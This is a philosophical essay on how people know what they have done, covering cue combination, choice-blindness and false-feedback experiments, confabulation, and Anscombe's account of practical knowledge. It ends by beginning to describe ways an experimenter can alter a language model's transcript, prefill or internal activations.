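The cue-combination account allows for both kinds of evidence. On this account, a person's sense of what she did depends on her intention, the prediction from her motor command, and what she sees, hears and feels. More reliable cues count for more. Lind and colleagues say their view is close to this one.

For something measurable, such as the direction of a hand, the account can be written as a weighted average. Suppose the hand feels as if it went in direction *f* and looks as if it went in direction *v*, and that the typical errors of feeling and sight are σ_f and σ_v. The best estimate is

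(f/σ_f² + v/σ_v²) / (1/σ_f² + 1/σ_v²).

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a participant's hand feels as if it went 10 degrees to the left, give or take 6 degrees, while the line looks straight, give or take 2. Sight then gets nine times the weight of feeling, so she estimates that her hand went 1 degree to the left. Her intention to draw a straight line would bring the estimate even closer to zero. She would greatly underestimate the angle, as Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants did, even though she had combined the evidence sensibly.

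The formula does not explain all the results. An average of "straight" and "10 degrees left" can't point to the right. Random errors might put some answers on the wrong side, but most people should still have given the correct direction, and nine of the thirteen did not.

Averaging also makes sense only if the cues concern the same event. If the hand feels as if it moved in one direction and the line goes off at 60 degrees to it, the more likely explanation is that the line does not show the movement accurately. This would explain why people noticed the large rotation in the tracking task, why speakers detected more exchanges when the timing was poor, and why nobody expects speakers to accept "mat" when they said "cat".

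Someone who hears the wrong word in her own voice has to decide whether she misspoke or her voice was replaced, much as someone holding a swapped photograph has to decide whether to trust her memory. Participants in the Stroop test made real errors about 2 per cent of the time. A slip was therefore unlikely on any one trial, but still a more natural explanation than a hidden experimenter replacing the speaker's voice.

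The shared cursor experiment is also consistent with this. Because two people were pushing the board, the student had weak evidence about who had stopped the cursor, so a thought about the swan could affect her judgment more than if she had been moving the mouse alone.

The account can fit almost any result. One can say that hearing is reliable if people accept the false words in their headphones as their own, or that another cue outweighed hearing if they don't. To test the account, researchers would have to measure the reliability of each cue separately and then predict what people will report. They could, for instance, add noise to the headset, which should make speakers rely less on what they hear and accept fewer false words if the account is right.

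### What stays accurate when the report is wrong

The experiments in which people drew, typed or spoke differ in whether the feedback agreed with what the person meant to do.

| What the experimenter altered | What the person meant to do | What she did | What she saw or heard | What she tended to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a line | Draw straight ahead | Moved at an angle | A straight line | Too small an angle, or the wrong direction |
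| Typing error, corrected | Type the word correctly | Made an error | The correct word | No error |
| Correct typing, error inserted | Type the word correctly | Typed it correctly | An error | An error |
| Spoken word | Say "grey" | Said "grey" | "Green" | A slip, or "green" |

The last two rows are the best evidence here that people use what they see and hear to find out what they have just done. In those cases, people reported a mistake even though their intention and their action were both correct, so they were not just reporting what they meant to do. In the first two rows, people could have reported their intention without relying on the screen.

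But they still kept track of some things. Knoblich and Repp describe the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's distinction between intentions about the future, intentions about what to do now, and the motor intentions that guide the movement itself. A typist might plan to finish a letter, mean to type the word "grey" now, and move a finger towards the G. She could be right about what she is doing at one of these levels and wrong at another.

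The movements often stayed accurate. The hand took the slanted path that made the line look straight, and the typists' timing differed between correct and incorrect keystrokes. People had information good enough to control the action, but they did not or could not use it when they reported what they had done.

The speakers still knew what they meant. In 42 of the 91 undetected exchanges, they named the right colour to correct what they thought they had said. They were wrong about which word they had said, and the word lies between the meaning they wanted to express and the movements of the mouth.

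It is unknown whether the speakers' control of their speech also kept track of the word they really said. Researchers could check by measuring how quickly people speak after an inserted word. If they slow down as they do after a real slip, the false word has affected the control of their speech as well as their report. If they carry on at full speed, as the typists did after an inserted error, their speech is still following the word they really said.

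## What do the false explanations show about self-knowledge?

Many of the speakers in the headset experiment were wrong about which word they had said but right about what they meant. An older line of research describes people who know what they did but are wrong about why.

The best-known example comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

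Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. Someone explaining her own choice looks for a plausible cause, much as she would if explaining a stranger's. She will be right when the true cause is obvious, but wrong when it is unexpected, such as the chosen item's position.

Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. When the other students were then shown the passage and asked what effect it would have had, their predictions closely matched these mistaken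 reports. The students who had read the passage in the story explained its effect no better than those who were only predicting it, and made the same mistake, so both groups were probably relying on common assumptions about what moves readers.

### What the stockings leave open

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Suppose 40 out of 100 shoppers choose the pair on the right, but only 25 would have if position made no difference. Position then swayed at least 15 people, but nobody can tell which of the 40 they were.

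A shopper may have given a true reason even if position influenced her choice. If the last pair felt softer to her, that feeling may well be why she chose it, even though she didn't know where the feeling came from. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further, arguing that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself. On this argument, a shopper can know by introspection that she compared the pairs of stockings and that the last one seemed best, without knowing what made it seem best. This fairly limits what the stocking study proves, but it still leaves people knowing less than they usually think they do, because a shopper who says she chose a pair because it was softer normally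 means that its softness caused her to choose it.

The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people only after they had chosen, and they acknowledge that people might do better if interrupted during a decision or trained to attend to it.

### Explaining a movement without knowing its cause

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. People who have had this operation are called split-brain patients. Each half of their brain receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, but usually only the left half can speak.

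The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) describes a test he devised with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had seen the bird's foot but not the snow, so he explained the shovel in terms of the bird.

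LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today*, describe a patient who could read with both hemispheres. When researchers showed the words "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood. When they asked him why, he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." LeDoux, Michel and Lau suggest that people find it stressful to see their own body do something they did not initiate, and that making up a reason relieves the stress.

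In the split-brain studies, unlike the stockings study, the researchers knew what had caused each movement. But surgery had cut the main route by which the patients' speaking hemisphere would normally get this information. The patients show that a person can explain a movement fluently and sincerely without knowing its cause, but not that people with intact brains usually do so.

There are also reasons for caution about the patients themselves. *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view and report them aloud. So the speaking hemisphere may have registered that something appeared on the left, though detecting it would not reveal that the picture showed snow. Gazzaniga warns against generalising even from one patient to another, because most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even the simplest language.

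Swapping a choice lets researchers catch a false explanation from one person on one trial, without brain surgery. A participant who explains her choice by praising earrings that only the swapped-in woman wears can't be right, though the shopper might be. The participant also seems to be wrong about what she chose, whereas the shopper knew which stockings she had picked and the patient knew that he had stood up.

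### Reading one's own mind

One explanation is that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances. A man who has never considered whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it. Bem thought people do this mainly when they have no clear feeling about the matter.

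The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further, holding that people never have direct access to their own judgements and decisions. In his view, they interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to understand others, though they have more evidence about themselves, including feelings, mental images and the words that run through their heads. Self-knowledge feels direct because they make this interpretation too quickly to notice.

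This interpretive view easily explains why a participant accepts a swap. She knows that she pointed at a picture and that the experimenter then slid one towards her, so the obvious interpretation is that this is the one she chose. She then looks for what could have attracted her and finds dark hair or earrings. She would go through the same process after an ordinary choice, which would explain why explanations of real and swapped choices sound so alike.

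Researchers could test this by giving the card to a stranger, saying that somebody chose this woman, and asking why. If participants are only interpreting the card after a swap, their reasons should resemble the stranger's as closely as the two groups of Updike's readers resembled each other. Any reasons that fit the original face better would have to come from something the stranger lacks.

The remark about a smile, made by someone holding a picture of a solemn woman, is a reason of this kind. Carruthers could reply that a remembered image of the first face is also evidence for the participant to interpret. This reply fits his view, but it means the participant relied on more than an observer could see.

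A false-heartbeat experiment that Nisbett and Wilson recount gives the interpretive view mixed support. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides of snakes to people who feared them, along with slides of the word "shock" that were followed by an electric shock. Participants heard what they took to be their own heartbeat, which sped up for the word but never for the snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were noise.

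The participants seem to have treated the sounds as evidence that snakes did not frighten them. But when the researchers asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no drop in fear. In most of the comparable experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour likewise changed but their reports did not. This is a problem for the interpretive view, because if people work out their attitudes from evidence and then report the result, their reports should change too.

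### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran thinks that the interpretive view leaves out what is distinctive about a person's knowledge of her own attitudes. If somebody asks whether she thinks it will rain, she thinks about the weather rather than examining her past behaviour or her feelings. She knows what she believes by deciding whether it will rain.

Moran contrasts this with a woman who accepts her therapist's evidence that she believes her brother betrayed her, although she finds no reason to think he did. She knows about her belief as she might know about someone else's, and she cannot state it as her own view of her brother. Moran takes self-knowledge that rests only on such evidence to be a sign that something has gone wrong.

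Matthew Boyle defends the related view that a belief is something a person actively maintains while she takes it to be true, rather than something an earlier decision leaves behind in her mind. Someone who asks her "Why do you believe that?" is therefore asking for her present reasons, not for the history of her belief.

A defender of this view can say the same about the participant with the card. When she is asked why she chose this woman, she looks at the face and considers what is attractive about it. She would then really be answering which face is better now, and she would know her answer because she has just made up her mind. She may be wrong about which face she pointed at a few seconds ago, but Moran and Boyle do not claim that people know their past choices by making up their minds.

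This reply has two weaknesses. First, the participant can see only one face, so she can say what she likes about it, but she needs her memory to judge it better than the other. Second, if the card changes her preference, she may not have made up her mind on the merits of the faces. The philosopher Dominic Lopes suggests that participants come to prefer the face because they believe they chose it, and that their reasons follow the preference. Moran's view requires the preference to depend on what the participant takes to be reasons for it, but if Lopes is right, it depends on her false belief about which face she chose.

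### Is the choice wrong or new?

Some philosophers argue that in many accepted swaps, the person is not mistaken about what they chose. They start from ordinary confabulation, where a person can give a false reason for a choice while reporting the choice itself correctly. A man who buys wine for its label and says he chose it for the grape is wrong about his reason, but he knows which bottle he bought.

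An accepted swap does not fit this pattern, because the participant pointed at one face and is now defending the other. Either she is wrong about what her choice is (choice error), or her choice has changed (choice change). If it has changed, she now favours the new face and is right about what she favours, but does not realise that she has changed her mind or why.

The philosophers give three reasons for taking choice change seriously. First, researchers should believe people's sincere reports about their preferences unless they have good reason not to, and a conflicting earlier choice is not enough, because people often change their minds. Second, participants' later choices tend to move towards the option they defended, which suggests that they meant what they said. Third, much psychological research has found that people's surroundings influence their attitudes without their noticing,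 so it would not be surprising if a false record did too.

They think choice change fits moral and political opinions particularly well, but they do not claim that it explains every accepted swap. If they are right, participants who accept a swap can still know what they prefer, but their preferences are unstable and they are unaware of how easily somebody can change them.

This argument's starting point depends on what counts as confabulation. If any sincere but baseless explanation counts, a participant who says she pointed at this woman because of the woman's earrings is confabulating, even if she now prefers that woman. Davies makes a similar point against Lopes in *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*, arguing that on some definitions people confabulate whether or not their preferences have changed.

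Davies also doubts that the same explanation works for every kind of attitude. Lopes suggests that people distort their preferences when they try to put reasons into words. This is plausible for a choice between desserts, which a person may never have had to justify, but less so for moral opinions, since most people have already thought about their reasons for them. Davies therefore sees a difficulty with moral opinions, where other defenders of choice change think their idea fits best.

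### Do people's reports fit a change of mind?

Participants often say "I chose her because", and they use the past tense about as often after a swap as after an ordinary choice. After a swap, this statement is false if taken literally, because they chose someone else a few seconds earlier. The principle that researchers should believe sincere reports therefore does not clearly favour choice change. To use it that way, researchers have to treat a statement about a past choice as a statement about a present preference.

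People who explain a choice are sometimes also saying what they like about it. A diner who says "I ordered the fish because it's lighter" may be recommending the fish as much as explaining her order. But the participant also accepts that she chose the woman on the card, so she is wrong about the past even if she is right about what she likes now.

On Lopes's account, choice change depends on choice error. The participant first believes, wrongly, that she chose this face, and this belief then changes her preference. The two readings are therefore not strict alternatives. A choice is an event that happened at a particular time, whereas a preference is a state that can change afterwards, so she can be wrong about which face she chose but right about which one she now prefers.

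Reports that mention the original face are harder to explain as a change of mind. Someone who now preferred the solemn woman would have no reason to praise a smile. People who missed a swap and then defended their original investment preference, or the AI answer they had first picked, also seem to have kept their preference and been wrong only about which option the record showed. Davies argues that neither confabulation nor changing preferences explains what such people get right.

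He suggests that people make up reasons when they don't remember what mattered to them, and give true reasons when they do. This may explain some cases, but not those in the experiment by Sagana and colleagues, where people didn't notice a false rating even though they could still recall their own.

Accurate recall also counts against choice change, because people who change their minds without noticing tend to misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on busing, the policy of taking children to schools in other areas to achieve racial integration. The researchers recorded high school students' opinions, then put them in groups of three who agreed. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side.

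Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked what they had originally thought and warned that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered opposing busing all along. Students in a control group remembered their original opinions accurately. None of the students the discussion had influenced said it had changed their view.

If the false ratings had changed people's minds in the same way, many should have remembered the false rating as their own, but hardly any did. The comparison is inexact because Sagana's participants, unlike the students, had reason to doubt the false version and may have judged the faces afresh. Even so, their judgements probably did not change much, since they returned so easily to where they started.

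Later preferences also don't establish whether people had changed their minds when they explained the choice. In the experiment by Taya and colleagues, participants on average still preferred the face they had originally chosen, even after defending the other one, which would be surprising if most of them had changed their minds. Changes in political views lasted longer, but giving reasons may have caused some of that change, in which case those people were at first defending a view they did not yet hold.

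### How to tell an error from a change

A clearer test would ask separately about the past choice and the present preference, as with the voter and the petrol tax. After a participant accepts the wrong card, the experimenter could show her both faces and ask which she prefers now, then which she picked before. The preference question would come first because the question about the past might make her suspect a trick.

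| Face she says she picked | Face she prefers now | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | She went along with the card, but no error or change lasted |
| Original | Swapped | She has changed her mind and can tell that she has |
| Swapped | Original | She is wrong about her choice but has not changed her preference |
| Swapped | Swapped | She is wrong about her choice and now has a different preference |

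People sometimes reverse a close choice even when nobody has interfered, so researchers would need to ask the same questions after ordinary trials and see how much more often people prefer the other face after a swap. They could also give the answer consequences. For example, they could let a shopper who has accepted the wrong jam taste both jams and exchange hers for the other before she takes it home. If she exchanges it, she probably still prefers her original choice.

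The third row would be the best evidence for choice error, but it would not refute Moran. A person could use the card to find out what she picked and still know what she prefers by thinking about the faces.

The fourth row fits Lopes's account, but it doesn't show whether the new preference came before or after the reasons. To find out, researchers could ask half of the participants which face they prefer as soon as they accept the card, and the other half only after they have explained the choice. If only the second group's preference has shifted towards the swapped face, then giving reasons caused the shift, and those participants were wrong about their preference when they began to explain.

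## Is practical knowledge partly observational?

A typist who blames herself for a misspelling that the computer inserted seems to have learned what her fingers did by looking at the screen. Cases like hers suggest an argument:

1. People sincerely claim acts they did not perform.
2. In those cases, what they observe determines what they claim.
3. The same process lies behind their claims in ordinary cases.
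4. So people's ordinary knowledge of their own acts is partly observational.

The word "partly" makes the conclusion modest, but Anscombe would still reject it.

### Claiming acts and disowning them

The photograph experiments are doubtful evidence that people claim acts they did not perform. Some participants who don't report the swap have noticed it, and those who haven't noticed it did choose a face and are wrong only about which one.

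Typists and speakers make clearer errors, but in many of these they disown an intentional action rather than claim one they did not perform. Anscombe's claim covers only intentional actions, and nobody intends a slip. A typist who admits to a misspelling she never made is disowning an intentional action, because she meant to type the word correctly and did. So the argument should start from the premise that people both claim acts they did not perform and disown acts they did. The argument is no weaker for this change, because if the typist knew without observation that she had typed the word correctly, it is odd that she gave up this knowledge when the screen showed a misspelling.

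What people observe also determines less of their claim than the argument suggests. A participant holding the wrong card could reason like this:

- I chose the face I pointed at.
- This is the face I pointed at.
- So I chose this face.

The card is relevant only to the middle line, which is false. She can't learn from it that she pointed, or that she was choosing when she did.

In *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, Haddock develops an example of Anscombe's in which a man is ringing a bell without realising it. The man observes that a certain person is ringing the bell, works out that he is that person, and concludes that he is ringing it. Haddock denies that this is the knowledge an agent has of her intentional actions, because the man had to identify himself first. The participant with the card, by contrast, never has to work out that it was she who chose, but she misidentifies the face.

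### Ground, check or guide

Even if observation settles which face the participant claims to have chosen, we still need to show that it also does so when nobody interferes. People give similar explanations in the two situations and can't tell them apart, but this is weak support. Someone who hallucinates a cup may say exactly what she would say if she saw one, but it doesn't follow that people who see cups are hallucinating.

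Suppose a woman works out in her head that 17 times 6 is 102. She then tries a faulty calculator, which shows 112, and decides she must have made a mistake. She changed her mind because of the calculator, but she had already known the answer without it.

Observation can play three roles in what a person knows about her actions. It is a *ground* if she knows what she is doing because she sees, hears or feels it. It is a *check* if it can make her give up an account she reached in another way. It is a *guide* if it helps her carry out the action, as sight helps a teacher keep her writing straight.

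False feedback shows that observation is a check on practical knowledge, but the argument needs observation to be a ground for it. A person who would give up her answer to a sum whenever a calculator disagreed is arguably relying on it not to disagree, but a lack of disagreement is not the same as support. Most people would also abandon a sum if a mathematician told them it was wrong, yet when they add up a bill, their knowledge of the total isn't based on what a mathematician has told them.

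Anscombe also has a reason to think that ordinary cases differ from the experiments. She says it is "necessarily the rare exception" for people not to be doing what they suppose, at least under the more immediate descriptions of what they are doing. Newstead explains that this is necessary because we recognise an intention to raise an arm partly by the fact that people who have it usually raise their arms. If people's actions usually didn't match their intentions, we would have no basis for saying which intention a person had. An experimenter can make errors common in a laboratory without making them common elsewhere.

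### What the participant knows as she points

Suppose the blond woman's picture is on the left. The participant points to it, but the experimenter passes her the picture of the dark-haired woman. Whether the participant is wrong about her action depends on how one describes it.

| Description of the action | Is it true? | What she knows as she points | What she says after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
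| Pointing at the left card | Yes | That she is doing it | Nothing suggests she gets this wrong |
| Choosing the face I prefer | Yes | That she is doing it | She still says so, but is wrong about which face it was |
| Choosing the dark-haired woman | No | That she is not doing it | She accepts it |

She needs her eyes for all of this, since she couldn't otherwise know that there is a card on the left or what the women look like. Anscombe allows for such background knowledge. Schwenkler gives the example of Vashti, who is cracking an egg. Vashti knows by ordinary means that the thing in her hand is an egg, and she couldn't crack it intentionally unless she knew this. But her intention to crack an egg doesn't make it one, so this part of her knowledge is not practical.

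The participant never acted intentionally under the false description, "choosing the dark-haired woman". She gets it from the card afterwards, so it is not practical knowledge that turned out to be false. A critic could reply that she did intend to choose a particular woman and no longer knows which. That is true, and it is the most serious loss of knowledge in the experiment. But she had to look at the pictures to know which woman it was, and afterwards she had to remember. The experiment shows how easily she can lose track of which woman she chose.

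Timing also matters, because the experimenter asks about the choice after it is over. For actions in progress or still to come, Newstead points out that feedback from the muscles takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, too late to tell the teacher what she is about to write. This is a good argument that feedback isn't the source of what she knows at the start, but it doesn't rule out that she needs feedback to go on knowing it.

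The line between past and present is also less sharp for actions that take a while. Haddock, following the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, points out that anyone in the middle of such an action has already done part of it. A woman opening a window may have unscrewed the lock, or begun to. So knowing what one is doing normally includes knowing some of what one has done, and a false record can interfere with that. If the telephone interrupts Vashti and someone leaves eggshells on the counter, she may conclude when she returns that she has already added the eggs. She would be wrong about how far she had got but would still know that she was making a soufflé.

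Anscombe can't in general reply that the experimenter changes only an outcome, the card on the table, and leaves the action alone, because she rejects the idea that people know their intentions and movements without observation but have to observe the results. Li (2026) discusses this idea as the two-factor account in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*. Anscombe thinks it makes the match between what a person means to do and what happens a matter of luck, or in her words "a grace of fate". If someone opens a window, the window's opening is what she does, and her practical knowledge should include it. But with the photographs, the participant had already chosen the face she wanted before the wrong card came across the table.

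### Whose mistake is it?

Anscombe's shopping list example helps show what kind of mistake the participant makes. A man goes round town with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists have butter on them but the man bought margarine, the man's mistake is in what he did, and the detective's is in what he wrote. The man wouldn't correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list.

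Now suppose he does buy butter, but someone swaps it for margarine on the way home. He unpacks his bag and says, "I must have picked up the wrong thing." His list and his shopping were both right, but what he now says about his shopping is wrong. He made this mistake because he inferred what he had done from the contents of his bag, as a detective would, after someone had changed them.

A participant who accepts the wrong card is in the same position. Anscombe says that a statement of intention can be false because the speaker is lying or because she does not carry out the intention. Neither reason explains why "I chose her" is false when said of the woman on the wrong card, since the participant is sincere and did choose the face she meant to choose. Her mistake is in her later judgement, so this is not the kind of case Anscombe means when she says that the mistake is in the performance.

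Some participants come to prefer the woman on the card. They have in effect changed the list to match the bag, which Anscombe thought a shopper would hardly do. She assumes that the list stays the same while the man compares it with his shopping, but a preference between two strangers' faces may change during the comparison. The photographs are a bigger problem for her here than on the question of observation, because a person can't use her intention to find fault with what she has done if seeing the result changes what she believes she intended.

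Anscombe's example of a mistake in the performance is someone saying "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. The statement is still false, so the speaker can't have known that she was pressing A.

Readers of Anscombe disagree about this last step because one of her examples seems to contradict it. She writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, then considers the thought that her knowledge would have been the same if the chalk had failed. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, argues that Anscombe is mocking this thought, which she attributes to an imaginary opponent. Nobody can know what she wrote if she wrote nothing. Schwenkler agrees that practical knowledge has to be true. If they are right, a person can lack this knowledge because her action failed, even if she misread no evidence. The typist and the speaker whose feedback was false acted without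 error, so their mistakes about what they did must have another source.

### What typing and speech add

The speech experiment comes closer to Anscombe's claim than the photograph experiment does, because some speakers corrected themselves without being asked about what they had said. What they heard changed what they said next while they were still answering.

The speakers were also wrong about something they had done intentionally, which was to say "grey". With the slanted line, by contrast, people never meant to move their hands to the left, so it is not a problem for Anscombe that they didn't know they had.

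Newstead argues that agents know what they are doing mainly under broad descriptions, which give the purpose of the action. This fits the speakers who remembered which colour they had been trying to name. But the speaker chose to say "grey" in order to name the colour, so saying it is not a bodily detail like the contraction of a muscle.

The drawing experiment counts against the two-factor account. If people knew their movements without observation and had to observe the results, they should have been surer of their hand movements than of the line. Instead they kept the line straight and were wrong about how their hands moved. Limiting practical knowledge to bodily movements is therefore a poor way to defend it.

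None of these experiments shows that hearing or sight is a ground for knowing what one is doing in ordinary cases. A person who shouts to a friend at a loud concert may not hear herself, but she knows what she is shouting. Researchers could test this by comparing speakers who hear themselves normally, those who hear only noise and those who hear a false word. If those who hear only noise can still say which word they said, they don't need hearing as a ground, and the false word misleads people because they use hearing as a check. If they can't, the argument for observational knowledge becomes much stronger.

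Such a test would leave out the feeling of the lips and tongue. Newstead discusses the philosopher Hanna Pickard's view that people know their simple actions through body sense, the awareness of their limbs from the inside. On that view, their knowledge would be perceptual even in silence and darkness. Li asks whether anyone could write with no sensation, not even the touch of the pen. Probably no one could, but that might be only because they couldn't control the pen. To show that sensation is a ground of the writer's knowledge, one would have to show that a person without sensation could write and still not know what they were writing.

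So the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one the argument draws. People use sight and hearing to check what they have done, and these checks can override a correct account, even of something they did on purpose a moment earlier.

### Can observation help without being the source?

Anscombe accepts that people use observation as a guide and, in effect, as a check. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's water supply. If there is a hole in the pipe round the corner, he is not replenishing the supply, and anyone who looks at the pipe can show him he is wrong. But she denies that observation is ever the ground of an agent's knowledge of what he is doing. She imagines a man who directs the construction of a building by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving any reports. He knows what the building is like because he has settled each step himself.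 She admits that he would need a superhuman imagination, but she means the example to isolate what makes him the agent.

The experiments are consistent with this, since observation can serve as a check even when it gives the wrong result. But they suggest that her remark that observation is "merely an aid" understates its role. A speaker who gives up a correct account as soon as she hears the wrong word is trusting her hearing over that account.

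McDowell, in *Zum Verhältnis von rezeptivem und praktischem Wissen*, reads Anscombe as saying that practical knowledge concerns an event that the agent may also know by ordinary means to be her doing. According to Haddock, McDowell thinks that agents often can't have practical knowledge of events in the world without perception. A woman opening a window may need to see or feel it move to know that it is moving. Her practical knowledge is that she is carrying out her intention in its moving. Perception then gives her grounds for knowing that the event is taking place, but not for knowing that it is her action.

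The headset experiment tests the part that McDowell treats as practical. The speaker really does hear a word, but she mistakes it for one she said. McDowell can fairly reply that she would have had practical knowledge only if she had said that word. But this means that a person may be unable to tell whether she has practical knowledge or only seems to.

Haddock agrees with McDowell that practical knowledge can need perception, but he worries that the agent might then be like the bell-ringer, who watches an event and infers that she is causing it. He suggests that a woman opening a window has a single piece of knowledge with two sides. She knows herself as the one acting, and she knows the window, by sight and touch, as the thing she is acting on. With her eyes covered, she may still know that she is opening the window but not how far it has moved. Sight adds to what she knows, but she does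 not infer from it that she is acting.

Li worries that calling this knowledge a "unity" may only label the problem, and tries to supply the missing explanation with Jean-Paul Sartre's account of perception. A sprinter sees the finish line as a place to reach, rather than seeing a neutral line and then deciding what to do about it. Li concludes that this kind of perception is part of practical knowledge itself, rather than evidence of what one is doing or only a condition for acting well.

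The swapped card doesn't count against Haddock's or Li's view, because accepting it takes an inference about an object after the event. Speech is a harder case, since someone who listens to herself for slips is listening as an agent. If hearing is part of knowing what one is saying, a false sound should damage that knowledge, and it did. But many speakers still knew which colour they had meant to name when they no longer knew which word they had said. The two sides of their knowledge seem to be easier to separate than Haddock's phrase "seamless unity" suggests.

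### Can an agent learn what she is doing by looking?

Schwenkler gives observation a larger role than any other sympathetic reader of Anscombe does. Suppose the man at the pump knows that the pipe often breaks, so somebody gives him a gauge that shows how much poison is in the water at the house. He knows that he is poisoning the supply only once he sees the level rise as he pumps. The gauge is a ground for his knowledge, and also a check and a guide, because he would stop or try another pump if the level stayed the same. His knowledge is still practical on Schwenkler's view, because he uses it to carry out the action. A shopper who means to buy butter does the same when he sees that he has picked up margarine and puts it back.

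The man's knowledge would be merely speculative if it had no influence on what he does. Anscombe recalls an example of Wittgenstein's in which leaves blowing about in the wind say to themselves, "Now I'll go this way." Even if the leaves were always right, their thoughts would not be practical knowledge, because the wind would carry them the same way whatever they thought.

The speakers who corrected themselves fit this view well. They heard what they took to be a slip in their answer and used what they heard to correct it. The typists fit less well. Schwenkler says that in cases like the gauge, perception can't guide an action without also being a ground for knowing about it. But the typists' fingers slowed after real errors that the screen concealed, while they reported what the screen showed. Something other than the screen was guiding their fingers, and they didn't rely on it when they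 said what they had done.

Anscombe's opponents have often started from a case of Donald Davidson's. A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing it. He would have to look at the bottom sheet to find out, so whatever he later knows about his success is based on observation.

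Schwenkler quotes Michael Thompson's reply that the man making ten copies would normally check them when he had finished, set aside the good ones and write the rest again. On this view, he is making ten copies the whole time, and knows it, even if his first attempt gets through only a few sheets. By looking, he learns only how much he has achieved. This reply works well if he can try again, but not if he has only one chance, as he might with a signature from a visitor who is about to leave. Schwenkler objects that the man at the pump may also use his gauge to find out whether he is poisoning the water now, not just whether he has finished.

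A typist who types a word correctly but sees it appear with an error is a more extreme case than Davidson's writer. He is unsure whether he is succeeding, whereas she succeeds but believes she has failed. But she may believe this only after she has finished the word. The cases would be parallel only if the error appeared while she was still typing and the researchers asked her then.

### Belief, recommendation or inference

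Davidson's example is awkward for David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, who tie intention closely to belief. Velleman holds that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do, and that it tends to make itself true because people want to understand what they are doing. He describes a man walking up a street who realises that he has forgotten why he is there, and stops until he remembers. Setiya holds that a person who acts intentionally must at least believe that she is doing something she means to do. Both think a person can form this belief without first having evidence that the action is happening. Observation can still overturn the belief, and it also helps the person carry out the action.

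The typist doesn't refute them, because she may have believed that she was typing the word correctly until she saw the error. Schwenkler requires only that an agent believe she has some chance of success, which is about as much as Davidson's writer can believe. Velleman's view also suggests why accepted swaps can have later effects. If people try to act in ways that make sense to them, a voter who has come to believe that she supports a tax has some reason to speak and vote like a supporter.

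Stout (2020), in *Practical reasoning and practical knowledge*, separates intention from any factual belief about what one is doing. He argues that reasoning about what to do ends in a recommendation. In the Stroop test, the speaker would judge that "grey" is the thing to say. Nothing she hears through the headset can make that judgement false, and many speakers held on to it. But she cannot know from this practical judgement what she is saying. She needs some other way to know that, and observation is an obvious candidate.

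Paul Grice and Sarah Paul think that people infer what they are doing. On Grice's account, someone who intends to do a thing wills it and believes that willing it will bring it about. Sarah Paul holds that people know their intentions directly, usually because they have just made a decision, and work out what they are doing from these intentions and what they know about themselves and their surroundings. A practised typist knows that she means to type "grey" and that she nearly always types what she means to, so she can infer that she is typing "grey". She does not need to look at the screen, but she relies on past observation of how well she types. If she does look, what she sees can strengthen or overturn her conclusion.

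Anscombe resists this with her example of writing on a blackboard. When she writes with her eyes shut and someone asks what she is writing, she says, "This is what I am writing," and doesn't add "if my intention is getting executed". Özaltun thinks the added condition would make the agent a bystander who forms a wish and then waits to see whether it comes true. Paul could answer that people often leave out the steps of an inference they make easily, so what someone says doesn't settle how she knows it.

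The inferential view explains the typing and speech results most simply. A speaker who knows what she meant to say but hears a different word has evidence that her intention miscarried, and concludes that she made a slip. But if she knew without inference that she was saying "grey", and then heard "green", she might give up her knowledge and report the same slip. Telling the typist in advance that her keyboard was faulty wouldn't help decide between the two views either, because she would look at the screen in both cases. The warning would weaken her inference on Paul's account and give her a reason to doubt herself on Anscombe's.

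## What happens when a language model's own text is altered?

Suppose a language model says that Felix is a better name for a cat than Otto. An experimenter can interfere in three ways. She can leave the transcript alone and tell the model that it picked Otto. She can edit the transcript so that the model's turn reads "Otto", or write the start of its answer herself as a prefill. Or she can leave the text unchanged and alter the numbers the network computes as it processes the text.

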